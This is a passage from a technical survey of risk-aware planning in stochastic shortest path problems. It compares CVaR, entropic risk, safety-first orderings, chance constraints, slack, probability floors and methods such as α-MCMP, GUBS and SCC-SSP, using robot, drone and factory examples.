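Meggendorfer (2022), in *Risk-aware Stochastic Shortest Path*, gives two exact algorithms for minimizing CVaR in ordinary SSPs. If each step costs 1, let n be a policy's VaR and Eₙ the expected number of steps still to come after step n, with finished runs counted as 0. Then

CVaR = n + Eₙ / t

For example, suppose each attempt at a task succeeds with probability 1/2 and t is 1/8. After three attempts, 1/8 of runs are still unfinished, so n = 3. Each of these needs two more attempts on average, so Eₙ = 1/8 × 2 = 1/4, and CVaR is 3 + (1/4) / (1/8) = 5.

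The policy with the smallest n may still take very long on its slowest runs, so the first algorithm tries different values of n. For each one, it copies the model once for every step up to n and uses a linear program to find the lowest Eₙ among policies that finish at least a fraction 1 − t of runs within n steps. It can stop once n exceeds the lowest CVaR found so far. The second algorithm is a form of value iteration that stores, for each state, a trade-off curve between the probability of finishing within n steps and the expected number of steps after that.

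Both algorithms take exponential time in the worst case, and the best policy may need exponential memory because it may have to take different actions in the same state depending on the cost so far. Once that cost has passed n, the policy should minimize the expected remaining cost, but when the cost is close to n, a slower but steadier option may be better.

In Meggendorfer's tests, value iteration was much faster than the linear programs. On a grid with 12,796 states, value iteration took 221 seconds, while the linear programs took over an hour. On a wireless network model with 87,345 states, it took one second, while the linear programs ran out of memory. The lowest expected cost in that model was 48.0, and the lowest conditional value at risk (CVaR) at 10% was 62.3.

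The algorithms assume that a proper policy exists. If failed runs have infinite cost, any chance of failure makes CVaR infinite for every t, so it cannot distinguish between policies when dead ends are unavoidable. The conversion that Kolobov and colleagues use for iSSPUDE problems removes the dead ends and reproduces the distribution of costs over successful runs, so a planner could minimize CVaR instead of expected cost in the converted problem. This would avoid rare, very expensive successes, but the planner would choose only among Max-Prob policies and would still ignore the cost of failed runs.

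### Other ways to plan for bad runs

*Planning for Risk-Aversion and Expected Value in MDPs* (Rigter, Duckworth and colleagues, 2021) ranks CVaR first and expected cost second. Ties in CVaR are common, because runs that are certain to stay out of the worst fraction don't affect it. In one of the paper's examples, CVaR is the average cost of the worst 10% of runs, and 10% of runs lead to a state from which the cost is 10. The CVaR is then 10 whatever the agent does in the other 90%, as long as those runs cost no more than 10. An earlier method minimized the worst-case cost in such runs, which was more cautious than necessary. Rigter and colleagues minimize the expected cost in them instead, which lowered the average cost in all four domains they tested, including road navigation with data from traffic sensors.

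They also assume a proper policy. In their method, an imagined opponent has a limited budget for making bad outcomes more likely and divides it among the possible next states at each step. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025) examines where this kind of calculation fails, so the policies may not always have the lowest possible CVaR.

An alternative is the entropic risk measure, which gives more weight to large costs by averaging their exponentials:

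(1/β) × ln E[e^(β × cost)]

With β = 0.001, this is about 36.5 for the elevator and 30 for the corridor, so the robot takes the corridor. Su, Grand-Clément and Petrik show in *Risk-averse Total-reward MDPs with ERM and EVaR* (2024) that a stationary policy is enough to optimize this measure. In 1993, Koenig and Simmons had explained the advantage of exponentials. With most utility functions, the best action depends on the cost so far, but with an exponential, that cost multiplies the value of every option by the same factor and so doesn't change their order.

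The planner therefore doesn't need to track past costs, but someone has to choose β, which is harder to interpret than "the worst 5% of runs". Su and colleagues also require the model to be transient, meaning every run eventually ends. A dead end where the agent loops forever violates this condition unless the modeler ends the run there.

### Harm that the cost leaves out

A cost function usually measures time, energy or money, and any harm it leaves out has no weight. Suppose a hospital robot makes deliveries at night. One route takes five minutes and passes through a ward, where the robot wakes ten patients. The other takes six minutes and wakes nobody. If both routes always succeed and the cost is time, S3P and MCMP both send the robot through the ward.

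The modeler can correct this by adding one minute to the cost for each patient the robot wakes. The ward route then costs 15, and the robot takes the quiet route. But if the quiet route has a door that jams once in 100,000 trips, its goal probability is 0.99999, while the ward route's is 1, so the robot goes through the ward again. Over 100,000 trips, it completes about one more delivery and wakes patients a million times. Under strict priority, a larger penalty per patient would make no difference.

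Testing could easily miss this. If the model treats the door as perfectly reliable, the charge works as intended and the robot takes the quiet route. When a more accurate model includes the risk of a jam, the charge no longer has any effect.

### Separate penalties for separate failures

Three changes to the model address some of these gaps. To compare them, suppose the careful drone also crashes once in 10,000 flights, and a third policy leaves the drone in the depot.

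| Policy | Delivers | Crashes | Fails harmlessly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fast | 0.901 | 0.099 | 0 |
| Careful | 0.9000 | 0.0001 | 0.0999 |
| Stay in the depot | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The modeler can give each kind of failure its own end state and penalty. Koenig and Simmons's planning model allows this because its end states can have different rewards. Suppose a harmless failure has a penalty of 100 and a crash has a penalty of 10,000. The drone then follows the careful policy, because its expected penalty is about 11, compared with 100 for staying in the depot and 990 for the fast policy.

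However, someone now has to compare a crash with a late parcel in the same units, and strict priority was adopted partly to avoid that kind of comparison. Counting a harmless failure as a second kind of goal would also avoid it, but then staying in the depot would count as certain success.

Separate penalties also don't rank what the agent does after a failure if the run ends there. And because they work on averages, they don't prevent rare, very large costs.

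### Avoiding harm before reaching the goal

A planner can instead rank avoiding harm above reaching the goal. Shakerinava and colleagues derive such an order from an axiom they call Safety First, under which a lottery with any chance of an unsafe outcome is worse than every lottery with none. They show that policies are then ranked by their probability of staying safe, with ties broken by their expected utility given that they stay safe.

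Putting safety first works well if a policy with no risk of harm can also reach the goal. In the original drone example, the careful policy never crashed, so it would rank first. With the figures in the table, the drone stays in the depot, because even one crash in 10,000 flights outweighs 9,000 deliveries. Strict priority causes the same problem as before, except that a tiny gain in safety now justifies any loss of goal probability. Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that lexicographic objectives suit only cases where the objectives cannot be traded off, and that such cases may be less common in practice.

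The two-level model treats all unsafe outcomes alike, so a scratched car counts as much as a death. Adding levels for death, injury and damage would separate them, but then the smallest reduction in the risk of death would justify any number of injuries. An unsafe event also ends the evaluation, so calling for help after a collision scores the same as flying on.

### Limits on the risk of harm

A hard limit allows a small amount of risk, which avoids the drone's paralysis. *Dual Formulation for Chance Constrained Stochastic Shortest Path* (2023), a paper on autonomous vehicles, gives each kind of failure its own probability and risk limit over a fixed number of steps. The drone's operator could limit the probability of a crash to 0.001 and put no limit on harmless landings.

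The limit rules out always flying the fast policy, but not mixing it with the careful one. If randomized policies are possible, as they are with the linear programs for cost constraints, the planner maximizes the goal probability by flying the fast policy in about 0.9% of runs. Over a million flights, this adds about nine deliveries and 900 crashes compared with always flying carefully. Avoiding a crash has no value in the planner's objective below the limit, so the planner chooses a policy that reaches the limit for a tiny gain in goal probability.

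Shakerinava and colleagues also point out that under such constraints, the best policy may depend on where runs start. Suppose the limit is that a vehicle hits a pedestrian in at most 1% of runs, and a shortcut at one crossing carries a 5% risk of hitting one. If only one run in ten reaches the crossing, always taking the shortcut adds a risk of 0.5% over all runs, which is within the limit. If every run reaches it, always taking the shortcut breaks the limit, even though the danger to a pedestrian at the crossing is the same in both cases.

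A limit of zero removes these problems, but no policy satisfies it if every policy carries some risk. Making harm avoidance the first priority would still select the policy with the least risk.

Limits on average harm also allow rare disasters. For example, a limit of one injury per 1,000 runs on average permits a policy that injures 1,000 people in one run out of a million. A limit on the CVaR of harm would restrict such runs more, but Rigter and colleagues note that it is hard to choose a threshold that some policy can meet and that leads to the desired degree of caution.

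## Relaxing the priority with probability floors and slack

A planner can also set a minimum probability of reaching the goal and minimize cost among all policies that meet it, instead of only those that maximize this probability. Researchers have proposed several versions since 2015, which differ in where the minimum applies, which costs count and what the user has to specify.

### Slack at each decision

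Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib (2015), in *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, object that a strict order rules out taking even a minimal risk for a large reduction in cost. Their planner still ranks its objectives but allows each one some slack, the amount by which that objective may fall short of its best value to improve the objectives ranked below it.

Their example is a car that can drive itself on roads with a speed limit of at least 30 miles per hour. The planner puts travel time ahead of driving effort when the driver is attentive and reverses the order when the driver is tired. With 10 seconds of slack on the expected travel time, the planner may choose a slightly slower route with more roads where the car can drive itself. On a map of part of Boston, the planner sent attentive drivers along a more direct route and tired drivers along a longer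 one on which the car drove itself.

The planner applies slack by filtering actions. In each state, it keeps every action whose value is within some amount η of the best, then optimizes the next objective over those actions. GPCI uses the same filter with η = 0.

Slack granted at each state can add up. Suppose a robot has to cross 100 rooms. In each room, a slow action costs 10 and always leads to the next room, while a quick action costs 1 and destroys the robot with probability 0.01. If η is 0.01, the quick action passes the filter in every room, because the filter evaluates each action as if the robot will act safely from the next room on. The planner then minimizes cost by taking the quick action 100 times, and the robot reaches the goal with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37.

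A loop can be even worse. Suppose a safe action costs 200 and always reaches the goal. A gamble costs 1, reaches the goal with probability 0.0001, destroys the robot with probability 0.01, and otherwise changes nothing. One gamble followed by the safe action succeeds with probability 0.99, so the gamble passes the filter. But a stationary policy that chooses the gamble repeats it until the robot reaches the goal or is destroyed. This policy costs about 99 on average and succeeds in about 1 run in 100.

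Wray and colleagues limit the total loss with a discount factor γ. If each decision gives up at most η, the discounted losses add up to at most

η + γη + γ²η + … = η / (1 − γ)

To keep the total loss within δ, the planner therefore sets η = (1 − γ) · δ. With γ = 0.99, 10 seconds of slack for the whole trip becomes 0.1 seconds at each intersection. But goal probability is not discounted, which corresponds to γ = 1. As γ approaches 1, η shrinks to 0, and the planner goes back to following the strict order.

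### Slack over the whole route

Dividing the slack between states can also make the planner too cautious. If the robot may lose 0.01 of goal probability in total and the 100 rooms share this equally, each room gets 0.0001. That rules out the quick action everywhere, even though the robot could take it in one room and stay within the total.

Miura, Wray and Zilberstein, in *Heuristic Search for SSPs with Lexicographic Preferences over Multiple Costs* (2022), apply the slack once, to the expected cost from the initial state. Their planner finds the lowest possible value of the first cost and adds the slack to get an upper limit. It then minimizes the second cost within that limit, and continues in the same way through the remaining costs. Each step after the first is a cost-constrained problem, which they solve with i-dual, the search method described earlier.

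On a search and rescue task, policy costs jumped suddenly from one level to another as the slack at each state increased, but changed gradually when the slack applied to the whole route. On one set of 30 random problems with about 88 million states each, the full linear program solved none within an hour and 2 GB of memory. The search methods solved between 26 and 28, and generated only a few thousand states per problem.

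Their theory assumes that a proper policy exists, so the slack applies to costs such as travel time, not to the chance of success. But the same construction works for goal probability. If P\* is the highest goal probability and δ is the slack, the planner minimizes cost among policies that succeed with probability at least P\* − δ.

### A fixed minimum

The user can also state the minimum goal probability directly. Steinmetz, Hoffmann and Buffet (2016), in *Goal Probability Analysis in MDP Probabilistic Planning*, call this objective AtLeastProb. The planner must find a policy whose goal probability reaches a given threshold, which is easier than Max-Prob planning because the search can stop as soon as it finds one.

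AtLeastProb ignores cost. With a threshold of 0.90, the planner in the factory example could return either the robot, which succeeds with probability 0.90 and costs $100, or the worker, who succeeds with probability 0.95 and costs $500. The later criteria add a rule for choosing between them.

### A fraction of the best probability

The criterion in *α-MCMP* changes the second MCMP linear program only by requiring the flow into the goals to equal α · P\* instead of P\*, where α is a fraction that the user chooses. The planner still minimizes the same cost as MCMP, which includes the cost of failed runs. This gives the criterion alpha-strong priority for any α from 0 to 1.

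In the paper's example, action a always reaches the goal and costs 2. Action b costs 1 and reaches the goal with probability 0.95. The highest goal probability is 1, so with α = 0.98 the required probability is 0.98. The planner takes a with probability 0.6 and b with probability 0.4:

goal probability: 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.98

expected cost: 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6

The policy is random because no single action succeeds with probability exactly 0.98. Action b falls short, and action a exceeds 0.98 at a higher cost. Randomizing between them lets the planner reach exactly 0.98. Raising the goal probability from 0.95 to 1 adds 1 to the cost, so each 0.01 adds 0.2, and the required increase of 0.03 adds 0.6. Miura and colleagues find the same effect with slack, and they note that computing the best deterministic policy is NP-hard.

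The program also lets the planner give up at any time at no cost. In this example, the planner could also meet the requirement by taking a with probability 0.98 and otherwise giving up, but at a cost of 1.96. If a were the only action, this would be the best policy, and the planner would give up in 2% of runs even though it could succeed in all of them.

This happens because mixing a policy with immediate surrender reduces its goal probability and its expected cost by the same factor. If a policy succeeds more often than required, the planner can always save money by sometimes giving up immediately. It does this even when it has several actions to choose from, as long as the required probability is below the success probability of the policy with the lowest cost per success, which in the factory is the robot. With α = 0.9, the required probability is 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855, so the planner turns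 away one job in 20 at random and gives the rest to the robot. On average, this saves $5 per job, and the factory completes 85.5 out of 100 jobs instead of 90.

A modeler could prevent this by allowing flow to stop only in dead ends, which the planner can identify in the first stage, and by requiring a goal probability of at least α · P\* rather than exactly α · P\*. The planner would then give every job to the robot. It could still reduce cost by choosing to fail if some low-cost action led to a dead end.

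### Comparison with a utility for reaching the goal

GUBS, Freire and Delgado's answer to their own objection, gives each run a utility of u(C), where C is its total cost, plus a constant K if it reaches the goal. The function u falls as cost rises but stays between two bounds, so reducing the cost can never add more utility than the distance between them. Freire and colleagues study the exponential version, u(C) = e^(λC) with negative λ, whose values lie between 0 and 1. A failed run has infinite cost and a utility of 0, and a successful run has a utility between K and K + 1. A policy with goal probability P therefore has an expected utility between K · P and (K + 1) · P, so it can rank at least as high as a safer policy only if its goal probability is at least K / (K + 1) of the safer policy's. With K = 19, this fraction is 19/20, which gives 0.95-strong priority. The best action can depend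 on the cost so far, so the planner must track it. Once that cost passes a certain limit, further cost hardly changes u, and the policy becomes lexicographic, with goal probability first.

For GUBS, the fraction is only a lower bound, while the success probability under α-MCMP is always exactly α · P\*. Suppose action a always succeeds and costs 101, and action b succeeds with probability 0.95 and costs 100. With K = 20 and λ = −0.1, GUBS chooses action a, because its utility is about 20, compared with about 19 for b. With α = 0.95, α-MCMP chooses action a in 95% of runs and gives up in the rest, at an expected cost of 95.95. Few users would want this, since the runs it gives up on could also have succeeded at a cost of 101 each.

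Experiments on one problem from each of three domains show how large the difference can be. In a version of the river problem with λ = −0.5, GUBS had a goal probability of 1 when its guarantee was 0.001, while α-MCMP with the same guarantee succeeded in one run in 1,000. But a user who wants a particular goal probability can't easily get it from GUBS. In the river problem, some values of λ gave a goal probability of about 0.6, while others never did, whatever K was. α-MCMP also has the advantage that its policies don't depend on past costs, so a linear program can find them without enlarging the model.

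### A limit on failure under either cost measure

Otsubo instead lets the user set the highest acceptable probability of failure, ε. The planner minimizes either the S3P cost or the MCMP cost among the policies that stay within this limit.

The probability of failure is hard to combine with cost in one calculation because it depends on whether the run ever reaches the goal. Otsubo therefore replaces it with a discounted sum, which adds (1 − γ) · γᵗ for each step t at which the run has not reached the goal. The sum is 1 for a run that never arrives and 1 − γ^τ for a run that arrives after τ steps. Its expected value is never below the true probability of failure, so a policy that keeps the expected value within ε also keeps the probability of failure within ε. The expected value approaches the true probability as γ approaches 1.

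Otsubo finds the best policy by setting up a game between the planner and an opponent. For the MCMP cost, the planner starts with a trial value c, and the opponent picks whichever is larger, the policy's expected cost or its failure charge multiplied by c/ε. If the planner can keep both at or below c, there is a policy that costs at most c and stays within the limit. The best attainable cost is the lowest c for which the planner can do this.

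The opponent can also put a weight on each number. For given weights, the planner only has to minimize a weighted sum, which standard value iteration can do. Near the opponent's best weights, two deterministic policies have nearly the same weighted sum, and the solution is to pick one of them at random before the run and follow it throughout. With the S3P cost, the planner must also track the cost so far and try limits below ε, because the average cost of successful runs depends on how many runs succeed.

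Otsubo tested the method on a simulated robot that crosses a square room with two obstacles. The robot moves at constant speed and adjusts its heading ten times per second, with a random error of up to 15 degrees. Hitting an obstacle or a wall ends the run. The limit on failure was 0.05, with γ = 0.999, and each policy ran 100,000 times.

| Policy | Average cost of successful runs | Collisions with obstacles | Collisions with walls |
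| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strict S3P | 19.34 | 9 | 0 |
| Strict MCMP | 19.32 | 12 | 0 |
| S3P cost with failure limit | 16.10 | 2,735 | 279 |
| MCMP cost with failure limit | 16.11 | 2,764 | 250 |

The strict policies usually take a long detour around the first obstacle. The relaxed ones more often pass on the other side, which is shorter but riskier. They reduce the cost of a successful run by about 17%, but have roughly 3,000 collisions instead of about ten. They save only about 110 units of cost per additional collision, so relaxing the priority makes sense if the robot can survive collisions, but not if they break it.

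Both relaxed policies failed in about 3% of runs, below the 5% limit. The approximation accounts for part of the gap. With γ = 0.999, it counts a successful 16-step run as about 0.016 of a failure, which is almost a third of the 5% limit.

Otsubo also raised the cost per step after a wall collision from 1 to 100. The relaxed policy with the S3P cost still hit the wall 264 times. With the MCMP cost, the robot never hit the wall but hit the obstacles 3,083 times, so the total number of failures hardly changed. MCMP's definition excludes costs after a collision, but Otsubo's model counts the cost of one step in the dead end before it registers the failure, so each wall collision adds 100. The failure limit restricts only the total number of failures, so only the cost can influence whether the robot hits the wall or the obstacles.

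### A floor on success and the average cost of arriving

Roche and colleagues' safety-constrained conditional-cost SSP (SCC-SSP) minimizes the S3P cost, which is the average cost of successful runs, among policies that reach the goal with at least a given probability. If that probability is the highest attainable, the criterion is S3P. They write that no existing planner targets this objective, but Otsubo's 2024 method for the S3P cost does so approximately.

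They chose this cost because of the failure-seeking bias described earlier. Under strict MCMP, the bias affects only exact ties in goal probability, but with a floor, it can matter whenever the floor allows more failures. In their example of a safe and a risky route, both routes meet a floor of 0.4. Minimizing the cost over all runs would select the risky route, which has an expected cost of 13, compared with 20 for the safe one. SCC-SSP selects the safe route because its successful runs cost 20, compared with 25 for those of the risky route.

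Below the maximum probability, however, the S3P cost is harder to minimize because the best action can depend on how much the run has already cost. Roche and colleagues prove this with a state that has two actions. A careful attempt costs 5 and reaches the goal with probability 0.1, and if it fails, the planner can try again. A gamble costs 1 and reaches the goal with probability 0.6, but if it fails, the run ends in a dead end.

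Suppose the floor is 0.64. One careful attempt followed by a gamble succeeds with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.64. The average cost of success is

(0.1 × 5 + 0.54 × 6) / 0.64 ≈ 5.84

A stationary policy can't switch after one attempt, because the state is the same as before. It can only randomize in the same way on each visit. To succeed with probability 0.64, it has to choose the careful attempt about 53% of the time, and its average cost of success is about 6.13.

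### How the algorithm works

Roche and colleagues assume that all costs are positive whole numbers and that a run counts as a failure if it exceeds a budget B. They include the cost so far in the state. Since this cost rises with every action, a run can never return to the same state, and the planner can work backward from the states with the highest cost so far to those with the lowest.

The algorithm has three nested parts:

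1. It starts with a guess λ for the lowest average cost of success.
2. It adds a bonus μ for each success. If the resulting policy succeeds too rarely, it raises μ, and if the policy succeeds more often than necessary, it lowers μ.
3. For given λ and μ, it finds the policy with the lowest expected score by working backward. A run that reaches the goal at a total cost of C scores C − (λ + μ), and a failed run scores 0.

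When the second part has found one policy just below the floor and one at or above it, the algorithm mixes them to meet the floor exactly. The average cost of success under this mixture becomes the new λ, and the process repeats until λ stops changing. The result is again a random draw between at most two deterministic policies, made once before the run. (The printed pseudocode swaps the two weights when it updates λ, but the formula for the weights in the text is correct.)

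With a floor of 0.65 in the example above, the planner makes one careful attempt before the gamble in about 72% of runs and two in the other 28%. These policies succeed with probabilities 0.64 and 0.676, respectively. The average cost of success is about 7.04. At the end, λ + μ is 83.5, the value at which the two policies have the same score.

The scoring rule has the awkward consequence that the planner chooses to fail once a run has cost more than λ + μ, because reaching the goal then scores worse than failing. When the floor is not binding, μ is 0, so this applies to any run that would reach the goal at more than the average cost.

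Suppose a firefighting drone always reaches the fire, taking 10 minutes on half of its flights and 30 minutes on the other half, when there is a headwind, for an average of 20 minutes. Another policy lands the drone as soon as it detects the headwind, so it arrives on only half of its flights, but always in 10 minutes. With a floor of 0.5, SCC-SSP chooses the second policy, even though the first has the same 10-minute arrivals and also reaches the fire on the other flights. α-MCMP would also land the drone, but at least to save flight time. GUBS does the opposite of SCC-SSP when a run's accumulated cost becomes very high, because it then prioritizes success.

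### What the tests found

Roche and colleagues tested the algorithm on 16 problems, nine from Triangle Tireworld and seven from the river domain. For each problem, they tried 20 floors and measured how much lower the average cost of success was than with S3P. They also tested a linear program that used the same floors and minimized the cost over all runs plus a finite penalty for failure. At each floor, they used whichever of four penalties gave the lowest average cost of success.

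| Domain | Average saving with SCC-SSP | Largest saving with SCC-SSP | Average saving with the linear program |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Triangle Tireworld | 10% to 23% | 28% to 60% | 0% to 7% |
| River | 23% to 50% | 45% to 61% | 0% to 40% |

Each range covers the problems in one domain. SCC-SSP solved every problem in under five seconds, even though adding the accumulated cost to the state increased the largest model from 3,300 states to about 1.5 million. The linear program took up to 51 seconds.

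On one Tireworld map, the researchers tested how the penalty affected the probability of reaching the goal. With a penalty of 100, the linear program always reached the goal with probability 1, so the floor had no effect. With a penalty of 50, it reached the goal with probability 0.94 even when the floor was 0.15. Its goal probability followed the floor only when the penalty was small. SCC-SSP's goal probability stayed close to the floor throughout.

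These results confirm that the algorithm lowers the cost it is designed to lower. As Roche and colleagues acknowledge, neither S3P nor the linear program minimizes the average cost of success over the same set of policies. The reported savings also include some at very low probability floors. On the map they examined closely, S3P had an average cost of 47.1, while SCC-SSP reached 28.4 at a floor of 0.02. This 40% saving is the largest for the map, but the policy fails in 98% of runs.

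### What the user has to supply

| Method | What the user chooses | Limit on lost success | Cost it minimizes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slack at each state | Slack δ and discount factor γ | At most δ, but only for discounted objectives | Next objective in the order |
| Slack on the whole route | Slack δ | At most δ below the maximum | Next objective in the order |
| AtLeastProb | Minimum goal probability | Goal probability at or above the minimum | None |
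| α-MCMP | Fraction α | Goal probability exactly α times the maximum | All runs, until they fail or give up |
| Exponential GUBS | Goal utility K and risk factor λ | At least K / (K + 1) of the maximum | Exponential utility of cost |
| Otsubo's method | Highest failure probability ε | Failure probability at most ε | S3P or MCMP cost |
| SCC-SSP | Minimum goal probability and budget B | Goal probability at or above the minimum | Successful runs only |

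A fixed minimum is the easiest number to explain to an operator, but it may be impossible to meet. If the best policy succeeds with probability 0.75, no policy meets a floor of 0.8. Miura and colleagues give this as a reason to prefer slack. Slack is measured from the best attainable value, so at least one policy always satisfies it. The fraction α has the same advantage.

Slack and fractions differ most when success is unlikely. If the highest goal probability is 0.002, a slack of 0.01 allows a policy that never reaches the goal, while requiring a fraction α = 0.99 of the highest probability sets a floor of 0.00198.

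A finite penalty places a value on success, which none of these numbers does. It sets how much extra cost the planner will accept for an additional success, and the goal probability follows from that. With a floor, the required goal probability is set directly, and the planner accepts whatever cost is needed to reach it. In the earlier example of a robot that can retry a million times, the quick action succeeds with probability 0.999999, so it meets any floor up to that value. But with a floor of 0.9999995, the robot has to retry in half of all runs, and the average cost is about 500,000 steps.

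Above the floor, additional success has no value. If the factory's worker cost $100.01 instead of $500, a planner with a floor of 0.90 would still choose the robot, giving up five successes in 100 jobs to save one cent per job. The original objection was that a tiny gain in success could justify any cost, but a floor allows a tiny saving to justify any loss of success that stays at or above it.

The user can guard against both problems by comparing several floors before choosing one. Roche and colleagues' algorithm took seconds per problem in their tests, so the user can compute the cost at many floors and see where further increases in success become expensive. In the factory, raising the floor from 0.90 to 0.95 costs $8,000 per additional success. A manager can then decide whether a success is worth that much, which is the same judgment that setting a penalty would have required.
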